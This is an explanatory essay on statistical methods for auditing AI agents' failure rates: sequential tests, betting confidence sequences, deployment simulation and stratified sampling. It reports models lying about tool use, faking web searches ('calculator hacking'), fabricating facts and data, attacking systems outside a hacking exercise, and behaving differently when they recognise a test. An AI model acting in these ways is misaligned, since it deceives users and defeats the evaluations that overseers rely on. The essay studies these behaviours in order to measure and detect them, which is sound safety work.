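The statistician Abraham Wald went further in the 1940s and allowed a decision after every item. In his *sequential probability ratio test*, the auditor chooses an acceptable failure rate, here 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, here 1%. After each item, the auditor updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdicts so far if the failure rate is 1%, divided by their probability if it is 0.1%.

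The ratio starts at 1. Each acceptable item multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10. If the auditor tolerates a 5% chance of each error, Wald's rule is to reject the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, accept it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise read another item.

With no failures, acceptance takes

ln(19) / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.944 / 0.00905 = 325.4

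items, so 326 in practice. Undoing the effect of one failure takes ln(10) / 0.00905, or about 254 more acceptable items. The auditor therefore accepts the agent after 326 acceptable items if there are no failures, 580 if there is one and 835 if there are two. One failure is never enough for rejection, because 10 is less than 19. A second failure leads to rejection if it comes within the first 185 items, and a third if it comes within the first 440.

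These are approximate results for Wald's test and the two single plans:

| True failure rate | Accepted by 299 items, no failures | Accepted by 628 items, up to two failures | Accepted by Wald's test | Average items read in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | 98% | 415 |
| 0.4% | 30% | 54% | 54% | 530 |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 250 |

Wald's test makes much the same decisions as the 628-item plan, but on average it needs a third fewer items for the good agent and 60% fewer for the bad one. ISO (2006) describes sequential plans as having the smallest average sample size of all plans with similar statistical properties. But the auditor can't predict the workload as well. With a true rate of 0.4%, about one audit in four would need more than 628 items.

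Wald's two thresholds are approximations. A failure multiplies the ratio by ten, which tends to carry it well past 19, so the test is stricter than necessary in one direction and rejects the good agent only about 2.3% of the time. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) adjusts the test to remove some of this excess strictness. A bigger drawback for an audit is that the test produces only a decision, so if the budget runs out while the ratio is between 1/19 and 19, the auditor has no conclusion to report.

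### Confidence sequences by betting

A *confidence sequence* is an interval that the auditor recalculates after each item, with a 95% chance that every version contains the true rate. One way to construct it is with imaginary bets.

Suppose someone claims that the airline's agent fails in 1% of conversations. The auditor, who suspects a lower rate, starts with $1 and before each conversation bets some of the money that it will be acceptable. At a failure rate of 1%, a fair bet risks $99 to win $1. An auditor who always bets 90% of the money gains 0.91% on every acceptable conversation and loses 90% on every failure. If the claim is true, the gains and losses cancel on average, and no other way of betting does better. If the true rate is 0.1%, the money tends to grow.

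In a fair game, a player who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of *ever* reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a player who quit at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. This is Ville's inequality. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim at 95% confidence, no matter when that happens or how often they have checked the total. The running total is an *e-process*. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes e-processes as a basis for AI audits.

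With stakes of 90%, turning $1 into $20 takes 332 acceptable conversations in a row. Staking everything each time would take only 299, the same number as the fixed plan, but a single failure would leave the auditor with nothing. Being able to continue after a failure therefore requires 33 more conversations. The bets are the inverse of Wald's likelihood ratio, in that a failure divides the money by ten, and recovering that loss takes another 254 acceptable conversations.

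To get an interval, the auditor bets against every possible failure rate at once and keeps those for which the winnings have stayed below the threshold. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes this construction. After 200 conversations with no failures, stakes of 90% rule out every rate above 1.65%, while a fixed sample of 200 rules out every rate above 1.49%. The 1.65% limit remains valid even if the auditor stopped at 200 because the results looked good, or if the auditor reads on and the next conversation is a failure.

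Poorly chosen stakes delay the result but do not invalidate it. If the agent's true rate is 0.5%, an auditor who stakes 90% against the claim of 1% will tend to lose money and may never reach $20. The best stake in that case is 50%, and even then the auditor needs about 1,900 conversations on average. An auditor who does not know what effect to expect has to spread the bets, which also delays the result. When *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* repeated its simulation with an app that worked, e-processes detected the effect by 200 pupils per group in 17% to 21% of trials, compared with 52% for a test planned for exactly that many pupils. By 1,000 pupils, they had detected it in about nine out of ten trials. With an app that did nothing, they raised a false alarm in only about 2% of trials.

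The auditor has to fix each stake before seeing the verdict, and the odds have to be fair given everything seen so far. Ten attempts at the same task can all fail for the same reason, so the odds are no longer fair if the auditor bets on them one at a time. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles this dependence by betting on whole episodes.

An auditor can even choose the next item in light of earlier verdicts, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a sample chosen to find hard cases cannot be used to estimate an average failure rate. It can be used to refute the claim that a system performs well enough on every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. They planted a weakness in a simulated system that answered science questions, and an auditor who knew where it was could refute the claim after as few as 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who followed a sampling scheme fixed in advance often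 missed the weakness and passed the system, so how much a pass shows depends on how well the auditor searches.

### Auditing mislabeled records

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) tested betting methods on 33,403 wildlife records from cameras in Kenya. Each record has a submitted species label and an expert's correction. Companies buy biodiversity credits to fund conservation, and payments depend on such records. The diversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones. Because the experts had already checked every record, the researchers could replay an audit 100 times and compare each result with the truth.

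Their method, ATLAS, sorts the records into 46 groups by submitted label. Before each review, it uses the verdicts so far to predict the share of wrong labels in each group. It then draws a group at random, favoring large groups whose labels are hard to predict, and an expert checks one record from that group. ATLAS uses the difference between the verdict and the prediction to correct the estimate for the whole collection, weighting it to offset the unequal chances of selection. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, so the auditor can bet on it as in the airline example.

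The goal was to know the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The median number of reviews was:

| Method | Reviews | Valid if the auditor stops at any time |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, targeted selection | 603 | Yes |
| ATLAS, random selection | 814 | Yes |
| Ordinary interval, true variance known | 1,481 | No |
| Older confidence sequence | 4,021 | Yes |
| Serfling's bound, which assumes the worst possible variance | 4,154 | No |

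Most of the saving over the older sequence came from the predictions and the betting. Targeted selection reduced the reading by a further 26%, but this reduction depends on useful predictions. When the researchers reversed the predicted ranking of the groups for the first 25 reviews, the benefit of targeting disappeared. When they reversed it throughout, 35 of the 100 replays failed to reach the goal within 5,000 reviews.

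The intervals contained the true share at every check in 94 of the 100 replays, close to the guaranteed 95.5%. Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian model for estimating the diversity score. It needed a median of 250 reviews, against 1,625 for the version with a guarantee. Its intervals were correct at the stopping point in 96 of 100 replays, but correct at every check in only 71. An auditor who had to stop before the stopping point could easily have ended up with a wrong interval.

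A safety audit would probably save less. The variance that Lin and colleagues report implies that about 18% of the Kenyan labels were wrong, which is far above the failure rates that matter most for safety. In a collection of news text with 1.2% wrong labels, targeting lowered the median only from 293 reviews to 281. A margin of 2 percentage points is also too wide to help much in judging whether a rate is above or below 1%.

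### Election audits

Election officials have the most developed practice of reading until the evidence is sufficient. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they check a reported winner against the paper ballots. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) defines the *risk limit* as the highest permitted chance of confirming a wrong outcome, whatever the true vote totals. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes a procedure in which auditors draw ballots at random without replacement, update a statistic after each one, and approve the result once the statistic exceeds one divided by the risk limit. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand.

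BRAVO, a widely known audit of this kind, is a version of Wald's test. It tests the reported result against a tie, the wrong outcome that is hardest to distinguish from a real win. If the winner reportedly got 55% of a two-candidate vote, each ballot for the winner multiplies the statistic by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a risk limit of 5%, confirming a correct report takes about 600 ballots on average, almost regardless of how many people voted. If the reported share is 51%, it takes about 15,000. AI auditors likewise have to review many more items when an agent's true failure rate is close to the allowed limit.

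*RiLACS* (2021) applied confidence sequences to election audits and showed that auditors can stop significantly earlier if they bet according to the reported vote totals. If those totals are false, the bets will be bad, but the risk of confirming the wrong winner does not rise. A developer's own estimate of its agent's failure rate could guide the bets in the same way. If the developer reports a rate of 0.1%, the auditor can set the stakes at 90% without trusting that figure.

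The analogy is weaker for verdicts. A paper ballot nearly always has a correct reading that observers from rival parties can agree on, whereas the two teams that examined τ-Bench Airline disagreed about 9 of its 50 tasks. Betting does not correct wrong verdicts. If a reader notices only 80% of failures, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 415 acceptable items in a row instead of 332. Undetermined verdicts also require more reading, because the cautious choice is to treat them as failures, and each one then adds at least 254 items.

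An election also has a fixed population, since every ballot exists before the audit begins and the claim concerns only those ballots. The airline's stored conversations are fixed too, but next year's don't exist yet, and a retrained agent would need a new audit. Election officials can fall back on a full count, which settles the outcome. Reading all the stored conversations would take 25,000 hours and still leave the agent's future behavior uncertain. The airline therefore has to decide in advance what happens if the reading budget runs out before the auditor reaches $20. Withholding approval would be the equivalent of the election rule.

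## Which population do the items represent?

An upper bound applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the items. Suppose an auditor runs a new agent on 299 prompts chosen at random from the airline's large library of test prompts and finds no failures. The auditor can be 95% confident that the agent fails on less than 1% of the library, but customers may write about topics the library doesn't cover.

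Suppose the agent handles every ordinary request correctly but grants a forbidden refund whenever a storm has grounded the customer's flight. In any population, its failure rate is

failure rate = s × f_storm + (1 − s) × f_other

where s is the share of conversations about storms, f_storm is the failure rate in those conversations and f_other is the failure rate in the rest. Here f_storm is 100% and f_other is zero. If the library contains no storm conversations, s is zero, and the auditor will find no failures however many prompts the agent answers. Among customers, s might be 5% in an ordinary month and close to 100% on the day a storm closes the main airport. A perfect test result is compatible with any failure rate in use.

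A few storm conversations in the library hardly help. If they make up one prompt in 1,000, a random 299 prompts will include none of them 74% of the time. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general limit of this kind. Suppose the condition that triggers failures has probability ε in the tests and at least δ in use, and that a safe and an unsafe model behave identically whenever it is absent. An evaluator draws m test items and estimates the failure rate in use. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of that estimate is at least

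(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

where L is the difference in failure rate between triggering inputs and others. If storms come up in 30% of real conversations, the error after 299 prompts is at least 5.6 percentage points, however the auditor calculates the estimate. One of Srivastava's own examples is a self-driving car that engineers rarely tested in snow and that someone in a snowy region then drives every day.

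The proof assumes that the auditor has no data from real use. A random sample of only nine real conversations would have a 96% chance of including a storm. But an unreleased model has no real conversations yet, so the auditor needs a substitute.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's substitute is to have the new model reply to people who were talking to the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this procedure Deployment Simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each one with everything that came before it, which they call the *prefix*. They delete the old model's reply and everything after it, then have the new model write a reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the researchers' list. The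 researchers then settle on a grading prompt for each kind, and a language model grades all the replies. The share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the two rates.

For the airline, this would mean letting the new agent answer last month's customers, storms included. Nobody has to think of storms in advance.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all models that reason at length before they answer. The study tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including 11 for harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm, and 9 for the model's own conduct, such as inventing tool results.

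Williams and colleagues had access to OpenAI's own logs, but their sampling frame was still narrower than the population of interest. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic. People may well choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so the excluded conversations could differ from the rest in the ways that matter to a safety audit.

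The comparison is also limited because GPT-5 was the grader in both stages. If it misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. The study tests how well the simulation predicts the grader's flags, and close reading of the same replies might give different rates.

### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, publishing them and the scoring method before seeing the results. The first, which failed, was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The second was that the forecasts would beat estimates from OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in more than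 about 0.003% of replies.

The score for the first two was the average negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a rate of p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Under this rule, a forecast that is wrong by a given factor costs more in a common category than in a rare one, roughly in proportion to the true rate. The forecasts had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues give the rates for every category, in flagged replies per 100,000. These are seven of them:

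| Category | GPT-5.2, real traffic | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools tripled. The simulation predicted that increase almost exactly, which nobody could have done from the old rates. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

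The researchers attribute the failure of the first hypothesis partly to many rates barely changing between the two models, which made the old rates hard to beat. The forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is somewhat encouraging, but developers learn which categories have changed only after release, so it doesn't help them decide when to trust a forecast.

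On the second hypothesis, the forecasts scored better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). That result is weaker than it looks. The team's first forecasts, filed on March 6 before the release, did not significantly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The team then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team corrected two errors in the inputs, one of which had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were. In the paper, the team warns against treating the final result as confirmation.

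The third hypothesis held under the researchers' strong assumption that their audit finds every new behavior that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behavior with a rate of 0.003% would appear around 20 times in that many conversations. Their only evidence for the assumption is that the audit found *calculator hacking* when they later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, which had introduced it. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

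OpenAI gives more prominence to the direction of change. Across three releases, a category of harmful content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). The two methods differed in only five of these cases. Three of the five concern extremism, where every model scored 0.0% unsafe on the difficult prompts, which therefore predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

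The forecasts are clearly better than the difficult prompts at estimating the size of a rate. GPT-5.1 responded unsafely to 29.4% of the difficult prompts about harassment, but the grader flagged harassment in only 0.07% of its real replies. The first rate is about 400 times the second because the test set consists of prompts on which earlier models had failed. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, and forecasts and real rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy, since some categories are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, it is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the unchanged GPT-5.2 rates.

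### The calculator hacking forecast

The largest error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, the behavior that the audit had discovered. The simulation predicted that its rate would drop sharply to 1.7 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4. Instead, the rate tripled to 35.2 per 100,000, which is 21 times the forecast.

Chance cannot explain the gap between the forecast and the real rate. The forecast came from roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so it rests on three or four flagged replies. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for three failures in 200,000 is about 4 per 100,000, and the real rate was about nine times that. The bound was valid for the simulated replies, but GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the simulation than in real use.

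Williams and colleagues split the error into two parts by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real traffic. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rate on these prefixes, so any gap comes from the *environment*, meaning the software, settings and tools around the model. The gap between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own prefixes and on GPT-5.2's prefixes comes from the change in what users wrote. Each gap is expressed as a ratio. The two ratios multiply to give the full error, and they can partly cancel.

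The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used for the simulation and the software that serves real users, and they have since removed that difference.

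So the old conversations were a fairly good sampling frame for the new ones, at least between two models released a few months apart. Timing still matters, because in the typical category the rate changed more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. The researchers conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent traffic.

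### Agents need a simulated world

A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation, which the researchers can copy. An agent's next step also depends on files, databases and websites, which may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could cause the harm the audit is supposed to predict.

Airlines and other companies with customer service agents can avoid the risk by faking the tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes such a system, which runs 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and has caught faulty tool calls before release. Tools that change anything return made-up responses in the right format, so the tests leave out delays, stored data and side effects. They would not reveal, for example, that an airline's agent issues a refund twice when the payment system is slow to confirm the first one.

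OpenAI tried to make the simulation more realistic. Its researchers started with about 120,000 runs in which employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. A second model then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

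By September 2026 the method was part of a release decision. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The gap is too large to be chance, but the tasks all came from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI describes the result as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety among customers, who ask for different things.

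### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Outside auditors usually have no access to a company's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the real rates. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

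That is more than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The categories' rates span four orders of magnitude, so an outsider can tell a common failure from a rare one but can't tell whether a rate is 10 or 50 per 100,000. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the models that originally answered those users had never shown it.

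Outsiders usually cannot read a model's *chain of thought* either, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, since a grader can hardly tell that an answer leaves out doubts without seeing the reasoning that contains them.

WildChat is a poor source of items for auditing agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. An auditor cannot use conversations without long tasks to estimate how often an agent misreports its work on such tasks. Six of the tracked categories are the most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. A few extreme ratios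 probably dominate that figure, since these six are among the eight categories behind the average error of 3.6. But the six also did significantly worse on the likelihood score, which is less sensitive to extreme ratios.

Outsiders can also use public prompts to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Everyday failures may predict dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures too, in which case the agreement reveals little about high-stakes behavior. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open. They also had no real traffic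 from companies other than OpenAI, so nobody has checked whether WildChat predicts actual failure rates for those companies' models.

### Models that recognize tests

Test prompts can also differ from real use because the model may notice that they are tests, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each complete transcript was a test or real traffic. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

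| Source of the transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

In each traditional test set, the model identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

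A model that can recognize a test when asked may not behave differently in one. If it does, the auditor faces the storm problem again, with conversations that look real in place of storms. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test items as tests, mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, never fails when it suspects a test, and fails 2% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.02% on the tests and 1.9% in use. A sample of 299 test items will contain no failures 94% of the time. The auditor would need about 15,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and no number would be enough if the model recognized every test item.

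Reading more items reduces the chance error in such an estimate but doesn't change the difference between the rate on tests and the rate in use. A very large sample can even be more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value and makes the estimate look more trustworthy.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm false data would do. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% for the second rate. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long the model was set to reason. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of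 misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

An audit can also overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the rate in real use would be lower than 12%. The institute has not determined whether this is the case, and it notes that other companies' models have wrongly called real systems simulated before acting outside their limits.

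Deployment Simulation reduces the problem because real users wrote the prompts, but it does not remove it. In the Codex comparison, 9.6% of Astra's runs showed evaluation awareness, against 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original runs. The last figure is hard to compare because the original runs came from a mixture of models. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which a judge tries to pick out the real run. The judge chose Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and the same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than those of earlier models.

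### Conditions that the frame does not contain

Replayed conversations cannot include what users will do with abilities the old model lacked. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide no evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do, and they note that new tools, world events and seasons, among other things, can change the traffic. OpenAI's simulation also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model. However, early experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts. Very rare failures, unlike those that depend on new abilities, do occur in the population, so a large enough sample would include them.

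For a missing condition, the auditor has to write the items, which is often easy once someone has thought of the condition. Srivastava's large minimum error applies to an evaluator who draws items at random from the test distribution. If the evaluator can choose prompts freely, the guaranteed minimum error is at most about ε/4, which is negligible when ε is one in 1,000. Srivastava gets a large minimum error in that case only by assuming a trigger that, like a cryptographic lock, can be opened only with a secret key, and this assumption doesn't fit conditions such as storms and snow.

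Handwritten items can show how often the agent fails under the new condition, but not how often the condition will arise. Suppose the airline's new agent can book hotels, which the old one could not. The auditor writes 200 hotel requests, and the agent mishandles eight of them, or 4%. If 5% of customers ask for hotels, hotel failures add about 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and if 30% do, they add about 1.2. The airline can only guess at that share until customers start asking for hotels.

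## How should the items be chosen?

Even when the sampling frame matches the target population, a simple random sample can waste most of the auditor's reading. Suppose the airline now has 100,000 stored transcripts, of which 220 (0.22%) are failures. An auditor who reads 1,000 of them at random will find about two failures on average, and about one sample of this size in nine will contain none. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one, is √(0.0022 × 0.9978 / 1,000), or 0.15 percentage points, which is about two thirds of the rate itself.

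The airline also has a program that gives each transcript a risk score, based for example on whether the agent issued a refund without citing a rule. The program puts 2,000 transcripts in a high-risk group, where 200 (10%) are failures, and 98,000 in a low-risk group, where 20 (0.02%) are failures. The auditor doesn't know these failure counts, but does know which group each transcript belongs to and can read a different fraction of each group.

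### Stratified sampling

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the items into groups, or *strata*, before reading anything and draws a separate random sample from each. The estimate then gives each group's observed failure rate the weight that the group has in the population:

estimated failure rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (k_h / n_h)

Here group h contains N_h of the N items, and the auditor found k_h failures in n_h readings. Suppose high-risk transcripts make up 2% of the items, and the auditor finds 30 failures in 300 high-risk transcripts and none in 700 low-risk ones. The estimated failure rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0%, or 0.20%.

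One can also calculate it item by item. The auditor had a chance π of selecting each item, and the item's *sampling weight* is 1/π, the number of population items it stands for. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, adds up the weights of the failures:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i

where y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable item. Each high-risk reading stands for 2,000/300 = 6.67 transcripts and each low-risk reading for 98,000/700 = 140. Thirty high-risk failures therefore represent 200 failures in the population, which again gives 0.20%. The item-by-item version also works when every item has its own chance of selection, provided the auditor knows the chances and none of them is zero.

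The stratified estimate is right on average however the items are grouped and the readings are divided, as long as each group gets at least one reading. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof of this. A useless risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### How many to read from each group

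The standard error of the stratified estimate is

√( Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h )

where p_h is the failure rate in group h. (This leaves out the small correction for a fixed population.) For 1,000 readings of the airline's transcripts, it depends on the split as follows:

| High-risk readings | Low-risk readings | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | | 0.148 |
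| 20 | 980 | 0.141 |
| 300 | 700 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.068 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.141 |

The 20/980 split is *proportional allocation*, meaning the auditor reads the same fraction of each group. It hardly improves on a random sample here, because 20 high-risk readings yield only two failures on average. The 300/700 split gives the same precision as a random sample of about 5,500 transcripts. Reading 900 high-risk transcripts loses that gain, because only 100 readings are left to represent the 98,000 transcripts in the other group.

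The best split is called *Neyman allocation*, which Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, trace to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It makes the number of readings in each group proportional to N_h × S_h, where S_h = √(p_h × (1 − p_h)) measures how much the verdicts in the group vary. One more reading in a group that already has n_h of them lowers the variance in proportion to

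N_h² × S_h² / (n_h × (n_h + 1))

and an auditor who always reads next where this reduction is largest ends up with the best possible split. A group therefore deserves more reading when it is large and when its verdicts vary. For the airline, the product is 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 in the high-risk group and 98,000 × 0.0143 = 1,400 in the low-risk group, so the 1,000 readings divide into 300 and 700. The low-risk group gets most of the readings although it contains only 9% of the failures.

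### Allocating by guesswork

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the audit is meant to measure, so the auditor has to guess them. A moderate error in the guess has little effect. If the auditor expects two low-risk failures instead of 20, the rule gives a split of 575 and 425, and the standard error rises from 0.063 to 0.072 points. If the auditor expects none, the rule assigns no readings to the low-risk group, and the estimate omits that group's failures.

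One source of guesses is the confidence of an automatic judge. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 question-answering systems in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. People had already checked whether the cited evidence supported the answer for 1,000 answers per system, so the researchers could simulate samples of 250 and compare the estimates with the full results. They sorted the answers into ten groups by automatic score and allocated human readings according to how uncertain the scores were. Compared with proportional allocation, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

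In the best case, the human verdicts within each of the five lowest-scoring groups were all the same, so moving readings elsewhere added no error. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were close to 1 although people found support for only 77% of the answers, and the rule cut that group from 25 readings to five. Unequal allocation lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems but made it harder to choose between them. The system with the highest estimate was truly the best in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% under proportional allocation.

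Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, which samples each score group in proportion to its size and requires no guess about variation. In their eight comparisons based on human preferences, samples that ignored the scores had squared errors 7% to 62% higher than proportional samples. This is good advice for common outcomes such as preferences, but for rare failures, as the airline example shows, proportional allocation misses most of the possible gain. The auditor then needs to sample the groups at different rates, with a safeguard for the group that looks safe.

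The method in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* has such a safeguard. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the researchers treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of difficulty. They then add a constant of 0.75 to each group's estimated variation, which can be at most 0.5. The hardest group's reading rate is therefore at most 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times that of the easiest. The method needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that letting reading rates differ between two groups saves up to 12.9% when the judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other. Both savings are far smaller than the airline's. A large saving is likely only when failures are rare and the score puts most of them in a small group.

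### When one failure stands for 140 items

The standard error of 0.063 points describes the average over many possible samples, but the estimate from a single sample can depend heavily on one verdict. The 700 low-risk readings contain no failures 87% of the time, and the estimate is then typically about 0.20%. About 12% of the time they contain exactly one failure, which represents 140 transcripts and raises the estimate to about 0.34%, so a mistaken verdict on it would change the result by more than half.

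When a sample contains no low-risk failures, the ordinary error bar can be too narrow. The low-risk group adds nothing to it, so the standard error comes out at 0.035 percentage points and the 95% range at about 0.13% to 0.27%. But after 700 clean readings, the low-risk failure rate could still be as high as 0.43%. The group could contain up to 418 failures, or about 0.42% of all the transcripts, which is twice the estimate for both groups together. If it contained 300, the total failure rate would be 0.5%, and the auditor would still find no low-risk failures about 12% of the time.

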